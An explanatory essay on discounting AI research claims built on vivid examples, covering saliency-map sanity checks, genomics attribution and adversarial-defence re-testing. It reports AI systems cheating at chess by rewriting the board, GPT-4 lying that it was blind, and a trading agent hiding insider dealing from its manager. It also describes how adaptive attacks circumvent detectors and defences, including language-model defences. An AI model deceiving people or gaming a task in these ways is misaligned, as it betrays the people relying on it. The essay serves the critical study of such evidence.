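# How forecasters should discount progress claims that rest on vivid examples

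## What an example can show and what a forecast needs

Researchers in artificial intelligence often report progress by describing a new method and showing a handful of cases in which it did something striking, which leaves readers with the impression that it works. Forecasters want to put a probability on a claim, or a date on when people can rely on a technique for keeping AI systems safe, so they need to know how often the method works and on what. They can seldom learn this from a handful of striking cases, so they apply a discount, which means lowering the probability or size of a claim because of how researchers chose the evidence. Forecasters can base the size of the discount partly on history, since in several fields later researchers systematically tested what earlier ones had shown by example.

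Pan, Panda and colleagues (2021) offer a typical case in *IA-RED²*. They worked on vision transformers, neural networks that split an image into small patches and process them together. To save computation, they trained an extra module to score each patch and drop the uninformative ones. Colouring the patches by score produces a heat map that is supposed to show which parts of the image matter to the network. They printed their heat maps beside those of two other methods and wrote that theirs were "obviously" better at picking out the parts of objects.

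How much a reader can learn from liking three of these pictures depends on how many cases the authors tried before choosing which to show. If they ran three images and printed all three, the reader has a small but unselected sample. If they ran three hundred and printed the best three, the same pictures could come from a method that nearly always fails.

To their credit, Pan and colleagues state in the caption that they chose the pictures at random, and they also took measurements. On a set of images that come with outlines of the objects, their heat maps classified 70.4% of pixels correctly. Raw attention, the network's own weighting of its patches and one of the two rival methods in the pictures, classified 67.9% correctly. The difference described by "obviously" is therefore two and a half percentage points. Even that figure measures only whether the heat map covers the object, not whether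 the network used that region to reach its answer.

Vivid pictures usually serve as a demonstration, a worked example chosen by the authors in which a method or model succeeds or fails strikingly. The pixel count is closer to a systematic evaluation, which tests cases fixed or sampled in advance and has a stated measure and a baseline or control. A baseline is the simplest existing method for the same job. Here the baseline is raw attention, and 70.4% would have seemed rather good if the table had left it out.

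Readers cannot tell from the examples how many were tried. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines explanations that tell a user what change to an input would have changed a model's decision. Hand-picked explanations had quality scores well within the normal range, often near the middle, and only an auditor who could rerun the whole procedure had a real chance of detecting the selection. The same problem arises when researchers choose how to analyse a model. In the case studied in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), the conclusion about which parts of a model produce a behaviour flipped in 73% of pairs of defensible analysis choices. The most common conclusion pointed to the model's early layers and the next most common to its late ones. A researcher who ran only one analysis would have had a clear result without knowing that another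 defensible analysis supported the opposite conclusion.

### Three kinds of claim

How much any of this matters depends on what the authors are claiming.

An existence claim is a claim that something happens at least once, so one good example proves it. A particularly clear case came from mathematics in July 2026. The Jacobian conjecture holds that a polynomial map from complex space to itself must have a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which describes how the map stretches space near each point, is a non-zero constant. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on Terence Tao's blog What's new, describes a three-dimensional counterexample found with the AI system Fable. The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the single point (−1/4, 0, 0), so it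 has no inverse. This is quick to check by hand, and *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) repeats the check in the proof-checking program Isabelle. The counterexample disproves the conjecture no matter how many other maps Fable tried first.

A rate claim (a claim that something happens in a stated share of cases) needs a sample. *Lessons from a Chimp*, a critique from the UK AI Security Institute by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), discusses a study in which language models played chess against a strong program and sometimes cheated. The model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games and DeepSeek R1 in 8%, but the study's paper described both as "often" hacking the game. One transcript from each model would have looked equally damning. A rate is also unreliable if the thing counted is poorly defined.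 Summerfield and colleagues object that the study's counting rule could treat an unexpected move as a hack when it might simply be a bad move.

A guarantee is the claim that a method works on every case of a stated kind, including cases made to defeat it. For example, a developer might promise that no change to an image below a certain size will make a classifier misread it. Only a proof can establish that promise. A thousand altered images that the classifier reads correctly are not enough, because an attacker will look for one that it misreads. Short of a proof, the best evidence is an adaptive test, which somebody designs with knowledge of the method to make it fail. Surviving many such tests raises confidence in the guarantee, but a single vivid failure disproves it, even though that failure would be very little evidence of how often the method fails.

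Capability claims mostly begin as existence claims. Someone who asks a model for a proof can discard the failed attempts and keep the one that checks. In safety, failures can rarely be discarded. When a monitor meant to catch a misbehaving model fails, a bad action gets through, so its users need to know what share of bad actions it misses, which is a rate claim. If the model may be working against the monitor, they need something close to a guarantee.

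One experiment can be mistaken for evidence of all three. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about refusal. Researchers alter a language model's internal activity at one layer, and the model starts refusing requests. This supports the claim that altering activity at that layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the researchers have found *the* mechanism of refusal. Nor does it show whether the effect will survive new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), which a safety team would want to know.

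### Three fields that lean on examples

Interpretability research tries to work out which parts of an input a neural network uses, what its individual units respond to, and how its components combine to produce an answer. Nobody knows the correct answers to these questions, so researchers have often had to judge findings by whether they produce a picture that makes sense to a human.

Research on adversarial robustness studies inputs deliberately altered to make a model fail, and defences against them. The attacks have produced famous pictures. Because a defence implicitly guarantees protection, the field has had to learn how to test such guarantees.

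Researchers who study reasoning in language models ask whether the models solve multi-step problems by methods that carry over to new ones. They also ask whether the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, reflects how the model reached that answer. Transcripts are easy to read and quote, whether the model has done something brilliant or stupid.

The first of these fields has decent figures on how often papers offer examples alone. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) searched the titles of papers at twelve leading computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 and narrowed 606 results to the 312 that introduced a method for explaining a machine learning model. Of these, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a study with users. The 33% may be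 a little high because Nauta and colleagues did not read appendices. That share was also falling over the period, and earlier reviewers had found far less testing. In one review of 190 studies, only 21% contained any evaluation beyond toy examples.

Reporting a number doesn't solve this problem by itself, however. In 73 of the 312 papers, researchers measured only one property of their explanations, often coherence, which is agreement with what people already believe. An explanation can score well on coherence and still misdescribe the model. User studies have a similar weakness. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) argues that most explanations make users more satisfied whether or not the explanations are correct.

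Newer counts measure different things. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers and confirmed that only 128 of them, or 0.7%, included a test on people. The title's claim also needs discounting, because they examined only papers whose title or abstract mentioned human testing and so missed user studies described only in the body. Nauta and colleagues read the papers themselves and found a share about thirty times higher, though their sample came from top conferences.

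Joshi and colleagues instead compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with what the methods behind them can support. Between 47% and 54% of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allows, depending on how one treats stock phrases such as "the circuit". Language models did most of the coding, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as a sign that the findings are untrustworthy, which seems fair. But the gap was as common in the body of the papers as in the abstracts, so a forecaster cannot avoid it just by reading past the abstract.

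### The case for examples and the case against

Olah and Jermyn's *Reflections on Qualitative Research* gives the best reasons for interpretability researchers not to replace pictures with counts.

One argument for qualitative research draws on the history of science. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result, and it took many decades to lead to quantitative tools like counting white blood cells in cancer research. Spectral lines, the pattern of bright or dark lines in the light of each chemical element, became properly quantitative only when Bohr saw what they revealed about electrons. On this view, interpretability is at a similar stage. Its researchers still disagree about whether "features" are a sensible unit of analysis, and a statistic that discriminates between two hypotheses is not much help when nobody knows which hypotheses to consider. For example, a physicist in the 1800s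 listing explanations for the Sun's energy would have left out nuclear fusion.

Numbers can also mislead, as Olah and Jermyn report from their own team's work on dictionary learning, a technique for splitting a network's activity into recognisable features. One modification looked promising on summary statistics, and the researchers did not discover that the statistics were misleading until they inspected the features by eye.

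Olah and Jermyn answer the charge of cherry-picking by arguing that some observations contain so much structure that chance cannot account for them. They call this the signal of structure. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under the microscope would have shown something real even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and told nobody. The argument holds only if the structure is not an artefact of the instrument and does not come from some other source.

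Forecasters should accept this argument. If an example is rich enough, it no longer matters how many were tried. But the argument only supports claims that something exists. Hooke's drawings showed that cells exist, but not what share of living tissue consists of them or whether a doctor can diagnose anything by looking at them. Forecasters can drop the discount for the claim that something is there, but they should still apply the full discount to any claim about how often a method finds it.

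In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that reliance on intuition has already produced "illusory progress", because researchers keep leaving two assumptions untested: that a method reflects something meaningful about the model, and that the chosen example is typical of whatever it illustrates. They imagine a neuron that responds to white noise, like the static on an untuned television. An algorithm that correctly finds the single input expected to excite this neuron most may return a plain grey square, which is a terrible guide to the neuron because it looks nothing like the images the neuron actually responds to.

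Leavitt and Morcos also think that proving existence is usually a weak result, and they show how to form stronger hypotheses. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of the network" is too vague to test. "We should find feature-selective neurons" is testable, but finding some would prove little, because a few might turn up by chance. A stronger hypothesis is that removing neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. In the strongest version, researchers also state a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on combinations of neurons, and specify which experimental results would favour each.

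As a test, Olah and Jermyn would accept a pattern too detailed to be noise, followed by a check of every other place it could have come from. Leavitt and Morcos want a prediction that could fail, a baseline, a measurement in place of a visual impression and, where a method is supposed to help people, an experiment on people. The two essays agree more than their tone suggests. Both pairs would support a control test that runs the method where it should find nothing, and both distrust certain heat maps because the structure in them may come from the photograph and not from the network. Their main disagreement is about measurement. Olah and Jermyn worry that a young field will measure the wrong thing very precisely, while Leavitt and Morcos worry that without measurement researchers will see whatever they hoped to see.

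Other vivid examples have held up less well than Hooke's. Summerfield and colleagues recall the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and for a while this looked like a major discovery. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it, so the structure in Nim's signing came from them. Terrace had started out as an enthusiast, and the striking examples alone would not have changed his mind.

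Summerfield and colleagues tell the story because they see the same habits in research on AI misbehaviour, where the vivid examples are failures. In a much-repeated anecdote, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. People who repeat it tend to omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues ask that such examples come with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a clear description of the circumstances. Some researchers already state the limits of their evidence. Those who reported that a simulated trading agent had hidden its insider dealing from its manager wrote that they had a single example, which they framed as "an existence proof", and declined to say how likely the behaviour was in practice. Summerfield and colleagues point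 out that later writers still cite such work as firmer evidence than it is, despite the caveats.

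## Saliency maps and the test on random networks

The heat maps that Olah, Jermyn, Leavitt and Morcos all distrust are saliency maps, which mark the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's answer. They are very popular. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, counted more than 20,000 citations for one method of drawing them.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, set out the basic recipe. A classifier gives an image x a score S for each class, such as "dog". The score is a complicated function of the pixels, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it. The slope for each pixel then tells us how much the score would change if somebody altered that pixel slightly. The saliency of the pixel in row i and column j is the size of its slope, taking the largest value across the colour channels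 k:

M(i, j) = maxₖ |∂S/∂x(i, j, k)|

One backward pass through the network, the same computation that trains it, yields all the slopes at once.

The resulting maps look speckled, and much of the later work was an attempt to clean them up. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients does much the same, but averages the slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one.

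*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which alters the backward pass. Most units in these networks output zero when their input is negative, and the ordinary gradient flows back only through units that were active. Guided backpropagation also discards the gradient wherever it is negative, which removes the influence of units that lower the score. The resulting pictures are much sharper but no longer show a true gradient.

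Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stopped the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, which still records roughly where in the image each feature appears. They averaged the gradient over each feature map Aₖ to get a weight aₖ, added up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero:

L = max(0, Σₖ aₖAₖ), where aₖ is the average of ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) over all positions

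Grad-CAM produces a coarse blob, on a 14 by 14 grid in the networks used in the original paper. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this blob by the guided backpropagation map to recover fine detail.

### What the early papers offered as evidence

Simonyan and colleagues printed maps for randomly selected test images and entered their method in a contest for locating objects. The method got 46.4% of images wrong, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable for a network trained without data on objects' locations. Springenberg and colleagues compared methods on a handful of images and argued that theirs gave cleaner pictures. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) inspected a random sample of 200 images by eye. They acknowledged that without a known right answer they could only judge the maps qualitatively, as earlier researchers had done.

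Among other things, they looked at whether the highlights fell on the object rather than the background. Like Pan and colleagues' pixel count, this check cannot show whether the network used the object.

Selvaraju and colleagues measured much more. They showed 43 online workers maps of images containing two kinds of object and asked which kind each map was meant to highlight. The workers' answers were correct 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation. They also covered patches of 2,510 images, recorded how much covering each patch changed the network's score, and compared these changes with the maps. The rank correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, writes that nobody had evaluated any of these methods quantitatively,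 which overlooks these measurements of Grad-CAM. Still, a correlation of 0.26 is low, and Guided Grad-CAM, which scored best here, later did badly on a much simpler test.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran the control test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the trained network is replaced with a random one, which has learned nothing.

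The researchers destroyed the learning in two ways. In the weight test, they took a trained network, replaced the weights of its output layer with random numbers and redrew the map for the same image. They then randomised the layers below, one after another, until no learned weights remained. They also tried randomising one layer at a time while leaving the others intact. In the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. That network exceeded 95% accuracy on its training images by memorising them, but a network trained this way does no better than guessing on new images.

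The researchers ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, which they randomised in 17 stages. They also ran it on two small networks, one convolutional and one not, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits and Fashion MNIST's clothing pictures. They ran the label test only on the small networks.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared maps using the rank correlation between their pixels, calculated once with the pixel values' signs and once without. For the photographs, it added two measures of visual similarity, the structural similarity index and a correlation between the edge directions in the two maps.

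The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised. In the label test, the guided backpropagation map changed somewhat, but it still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized if signs were kept, but stayed high if they were ignored. A reader could still make out the bird in the photograph after several stages of randomization, so anyone judging by eye would have mistaken the random network for a trained one. The choice of measure matters for Grad-CAM too. On the structural similarity index for Inception v3, its maps scored among the highest, along with those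 of the two methods that failed, so the evidence that it passed is weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

### Why an edge detector looks like an explanation

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no network or training data, so it cannot explain a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with several saliency maps and found them strikingly similar.

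Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to work out why saliency maps show edges even when the weights are random. The network slides one 3 by 3 filter across the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel is then the sum of the filter's nine weights, counting only those whose neighbouring unit is active. In a patch of clear sky, all the units are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same gradient and the map is flat. At the edge of a bird's wing, some units are active and others aren't, so the gradient changes and a line appears. This happens with both random and trained weights. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, but don't prove, that deeper networks behave similarly.

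The reason is simpler for methods that multiply by the input: the photograph is part of the formula. Smilkov and colleagues had already warned in 2017 that an edge in the image could produce an edge in the final picture even if the underlying map had none.

People expect a network that recognises birds to use the bird's outline, so an outline in a saliency map looks like an explanation to them. Attention maps of text can mislead in the same way. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) shuffled the representations of words in language models and found that the attention maps still looked linguistically structured.

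### Yona and Greenfeld's reply

Even a saliency method that works perfectly can fail this test when it is applied to a network that reads handwritten digits. The correct map highlights the digit, because nothing else is in the picture. A random network of the same design also responds mostly to the digit, for the same reason, so the two maps match and the method fails. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this may have happened to guided backpropagation. ImageNet photographs have a milder form of the problem, since they tend to show one centred object.

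In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder: it determines both what the trained network learns and which images researchers test it on. Yona and Greenfeld therefore average over tasks t that the image x could have come from. Writing E(x; M) for the map of image x on model M, Mₜ for a model trained on task t and M₀ for a random one, the effect of training on the map is

Λ(x) = Σₜ [E(x; Mₜ) − E(x; M₀)] · P(t | x)

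Adebayo and colleagues had in effect looked only at the ordinary task for each set of images. Yona and Greenfeld built others in which a trained network must ignore part of what a random one responds to:

- They cut the bottom half off some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy.
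- They put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, with only the espresso counting towards the label. The trained network reached about 77%.

Guided backpropagation now passed, as did the plain gradient. For the pictures of the espresso and the baboon, both methods highlighted only the espresso when the network was trained and both pictures when it was random.

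Yona and Greenfeld support this with example maps, even though the paper they are answering is about the dangers of example maps. Examples are enough here because Adebayo and colleagues had concluded that some methods are independent of the model, and a few clear cases of dependence refute that. These cases would not be enough to show that guided backpropagation is usually accurate.

The original ranking of methods is in doubt. Yona and Greenfeld see no reason in these tests to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation, and they worry that the test, done properly, is so easy that it can barely separate one method from another. They agree that nobody should use a method whose maps ignore the model, and they accept that on ordinary digits guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one. They did not rerun the label test. Someone who sees a good-looking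 map of an ordinary image therefore still cannot tell from it whether the network has learned anything. I would make that the lesson for forecasters, except that Chaszczewicz raises a complication. Each failure is specific to a combination of method, network and task, so it does not show that the method fails everywhere.

### Do the maps help anyone?

A method could pass every control test and still be useless to the people who look at its maps. Müller reviewed 68 user studies from 52 publications that measured how well people did a task with saliency maps, excluding studies that only asked whether people liked the maps. Some studies found benefits, but it was also common for the maps to make no difference or for people to do worse with them. When people had to judge the AI, for instance by predicting its answer, the maps usually helped only where the AI was wrong, whereas they usually helped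 people classify images themselves only where the AI was right. The choice of saliency method made surprisingly little difference, despite a decade of work on better ones.

The answer can differ between two sets of images within one study. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), people who saw heat maps and the AI's confidence scores classified ImageNet pictures 6 to 8 percentage points more accurately than the AI alone. The comparison doesn't show how much of that gain came from the maps, since people also had the confidence scores and could judge the pictures themselves. On dog breeds, which most people know little about, people with the same kind of help were less accurate than the AI alone. The best aid for dogs was much simpler. People who saw the three most similar training images reached 82.88% accuracy, higher than the AI alone or people with any of the heat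 maps.

Maps have exposed a fault at least once. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search, and it scored only 82% on a more balanced test. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they balanced the training set, accuracy rose to 90%. The example is useful, but it lacks a baseline, because someone who sorted the network's mistakes by sex might have found the same fault. Maps can also hide faults. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) reports settings in which a model received images unlike its training data, yet its maps looked much like those from a model trained on such images.

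### The same habit in genomics

These methods have since spread beyond photographs. Biologists train networks to predict, for example, where a protein will bind to DNA, and then ask which letters of the sequence drove the prediction. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, collected 3,575 genomics papers published from 2010 to 2025 and had a language model extract how each paper checked its explanations. A manual check of 100 papers agreed with 98% of the entries.

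They report that 86% of the papers used a single explanation method, nearly half relied on visual inspection, and only 2.81% tested an explanation in the laboratory. Most showed between one and three successful examples, typically without saying whether the researchers had looked at others. The percentages are rough because the search also caught papers that mention an "attention mechanism", which is often just a component of the model. Even so, papers in this literature rarely report how many examples the researchers tried.

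Zhou and colleagues then ran the systematic evaluation themselves. They chose five proteins whose binding sites biologists have mapped, trained three DNA models on about 289,000 sequences, and held out one whole chromosome for testing. They applied five explanation methods to each model, including integrated gradients and a method that mutates each DNA letter in turn and measures how the prediction changes.

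The methods gave conflicting results. Across pairs of methods, the highest average rank correlation was 0.373 and the lowest was −0.021. Zhou and colleagues also compared the 20 letters that each method ranked highest. The best pair scored 0.494 on Jaccard similarity, the number of shared letters divided by the number that either method picked. That score means that about 13 of each method's 20 letters were shared, so Zhou and colleagues slightly understate the agreement when they describe it as fewer than half of the positions.

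To see whether the explanations found the real binding sites, they took the stretch of DNA that each method rated most important and measured how much of it overlapped the known site. These are the results for the strongest of the three models, which predicted binding with 85% to 95% accuracy:

| Protein | Why Zhou and colleagues chose it | Typical overlap with the known site |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, clear site; should be easy | Median above 0.5 for every method |
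| MAX | Long, clear site; should be easy | Median about 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | Very short site | Median about 0.2 to 0.4, near zero for one method |
| SP1 | Surroundings rich in the letters G and C | Close to zero |
| TBP | Surroundings rich in the letters A and T | Close to zero |

The two worst results, for SP1 and TBP, also need some discounting. Zhou and colleagues picked these proteins because they expected the surrounding DNA to cause trouble, so the near-total failure on them is not an estimate for proteins in general. The failure may also not come from the explanation methods. If the model recognised SP1 sites from the amount of G and C nearby, even a perfectly faithful explanation would miss the site. In a further test consistent with this, masking the letters that any method ranked highest barely changed the prediction for either protein, as one would expect if no small group of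 letters mattered much. There is less reason to discount the poor result for MAX, because it was supposed to be an easy case.

For a biologist choosing which letters to mutate in an expensive experiment, it hardly matters whether the model or the explanation is at fault. Researchers could still publish a good figure despite these faults. Zhou and colleagues print one in which the highlighted letters sit exactly on the binding site, next to a kind of failure they found far more common for most of the proteins. Their data include 1,808 sequences with a known SP1 site. If a method got one in a hundred of them right, a researcher would still have 18 convincing pictures to choose from, and most papers print no more than three.

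## Defences against adversarial images under stronger tests

An attacker can fool a classifier using the same slopes that researchers use to draw a saliency map. If making a pixel slightly darker lowers the score for "dog", the attacker darkens it, adjusts the other pixels in whichever direction lowers the score, then recalculates the slopes and repeats. After a few rounds the classifier usually gives a wrong answer, though a person can see no difference in the photograph. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example, which is an input that the model misclassifies even though it is very close to a natural one.

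Researchers define "very close" by setting a perturbation bound, ε, the most an attacker may change the image. Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as horse and truck. The usual rule there is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where δ is the change to the image and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single colour value. The attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8 on its scale of 0 to 255.

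Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change within the bound. Calculating it exactly is generally intractable even for very small networks, according to *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), so researchers run attacks and report the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. That share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack may succeed on more images. An ordinary network that classifies 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly has a robust accuracy of 0%, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026).

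The most successful defence so far is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. In the version that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published in 2018, training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here f is the network, x an image, y its correct label, L the loss (a measure of how wrong the answer is) and E the average over the training images. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the most damaging permitted change to each image, and the defender solves the outer minimum by finding the weights that minimise the average loss under those changes. Madry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the image to increase the loss and moves it back inside the bound whenever a step leaves it.

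### Attackers who know about the defence

Some researchers gave up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated all ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them.

One detector was a handwritten-digit classifier with an eleventh class added for adversarial examples. When Carlini and Wagner created adversarial images by attacking the original ten-class network, the detector caught 98.5% of them. They then attacked the detector directly, treating "adversarial" as one more answer to avoid. This attack succeeded every time, with changes only 10% larger on average than those that fooled the undefended network. The 98.5% figure was valid, but only for attackers who didn't know about the detector.

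Against attackers who knew about the detectors, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Six were also much weaker than their authors believed against attackers who knew nothing about them, because the authors had tested them with weak attacks. Performance also depended on the kind of image. On CIFAR-10, the eleventh-class detector had to reject 40% of natural photographs to catch 70% of attacks.

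### When the attacker's search fails

An attacker who knows everything about a defence can still fail if the defence disrupts the gradients that guide the search for an adversarial image. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this effect obfuscated gradients and describe three ways it arises.

Athalye and colleagues call gradients shattered when they are missing or wrong. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues get round this by running the network normally but, on the backward pass only, replacing the encoding with a smooth function that roughly matches it. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong but good enough to find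 adversarial examples.

Gradients can also be random. If a defence resizes each image by a random amount before classifying it, gradients calculated for one size are a poor guide to the next, but the attacker can average them over many random draws. Finally, some defences run an image through a long loop of calculations, and the gradients shrink to almost nothing or become enormous when calculated back through it. The attacker can approximate the loop with something simpler or rewrite the problem so that the search avoids it.

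In each case the adversarial examples are still there, and only one way of looking for them has stopped working. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- An attack that takes one large step does better than an attack that takes many small ones.
- An attacker without access to the inside of the network does better than an attacker who has it.
- An attacker who may change the image without limit still fails on some images.
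- Random changes within the bound produce adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- Raising the bound does not raise the attacker's success rate.

None of these should happen if the search is working. The third sign is much like the control test on random networks, because the right answer is known beforehand. An attacker with no limit on changes to the image can replace a picture of a dog with one of a truck, so any accuracy above zero shows that the attack is broken.

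Athalye and colleagues warned that their checklist might miss some cases, but other researchers began to treat a clean result as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) present a counterexample. Their defence adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs on the checklist. On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, the noise raised a network's accuracy under a standard attack from 65.44% to 70.26%. When the attack averaged over the noise, accuracy fell to 62.70%, lower than without the noise. One counterexample is enough here because the researchers relying on the checklist had assumed that it never fails.

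### Nine defences from one conference

A few broken defences are vivid examples too, so a reader should ask how they were chosen. Athalye and colleagues chose theirs well, by including every paper accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) with a claim, not backed by a mathematical proof, that its defence resisted attackers with full access to the network. This left out two papers with proofs and one with a claim to resist only attackers without such access. The remaining nine cover nearly all the claims at that conference that nobody had yet defeated.

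| Defence | What it does | Authors' own result | Accuracy when re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns colour values into rows of ones and zeros | 50% (80% with adversarial training) | 0% (30% with adversarial training) |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Over 60% | 0% |
| Randomization | Resizes and pads the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | Tested only with a one-step attack | 0% |
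| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks from distances to other images | Authors' adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with the nearest one that a generator can produce | Authors' attack fooled it at most 30% of the time | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on attacks against an earlier network | 16%, at about half the usual bound | 15% |
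| Adversarial training (Madry and colleagues) | Trains on attacks against itself | 47% | 47% |

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues circumvented six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly. The figures cannot be compared across rows because some defences were tested on photographs and Defense-GAN was tested on handwritten digits, which are much easier to defend.

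Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training had seemed to raise robustness to 80%, but actually lowered it from about 47% to 30%. The network had trained against a weak attack and had learned to resist only that attack.

Two claims held up, but one of the two defences, cascade adversarial training, gave little protection. The other, Madry and colleagues' method, scores over 70% at the same reduced bound. That leaves one useful defence out of nine. The count is a little unfair to local intrinsic dimensionality, whose developers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defence, but excluding it would still leave only one out of eight.

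Rather than showing hand-picked pictures, these papers mostly reported accuracies under a stated limit on changes to the image, which looks like systematic evaluation. But the researchers also chose the attack, and a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is, just as a well-chosen photograph does for a saliency map. "Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues then ran such an attack and brought the accuracy to zero. Both papers whose claims survived had already reported tests of their own defences against strong attacks.

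### Authors who tried to break their own defences

Researchers responded to these failures by testing more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose authors ran adaptive tests rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

Tramèr and colleagues then selected thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although the developers of almost all had already run such tests. The attacks brought most of the defences down to the accuracy of a baseline model, so those defences had added nothing. Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the developers of every defence. All but one group replied, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

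Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, and where they expected two to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They reported every defence they initially selected, so they did not pick the cases by outcome. That all thirteen failed is still weak evidence about the failure rate of defences in general, but it is strong evidence that an adaptive test by a defence's own authors is not enough.

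Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques for their attacks. Authors had often tested their defences by reusing an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without redesigning it. Tramèr and colleagues usually did better with simpler attacks aimed at the one or two components that mattered. They also found that some authors had searched for adversarial examples using a measure that did not track whether an attack succeeded, so even a perfect search would have missed some. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

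A 2025 re-test of twelve defences for language models repeated the pattern, with the attackers getting past all twelve.

### A standard attack

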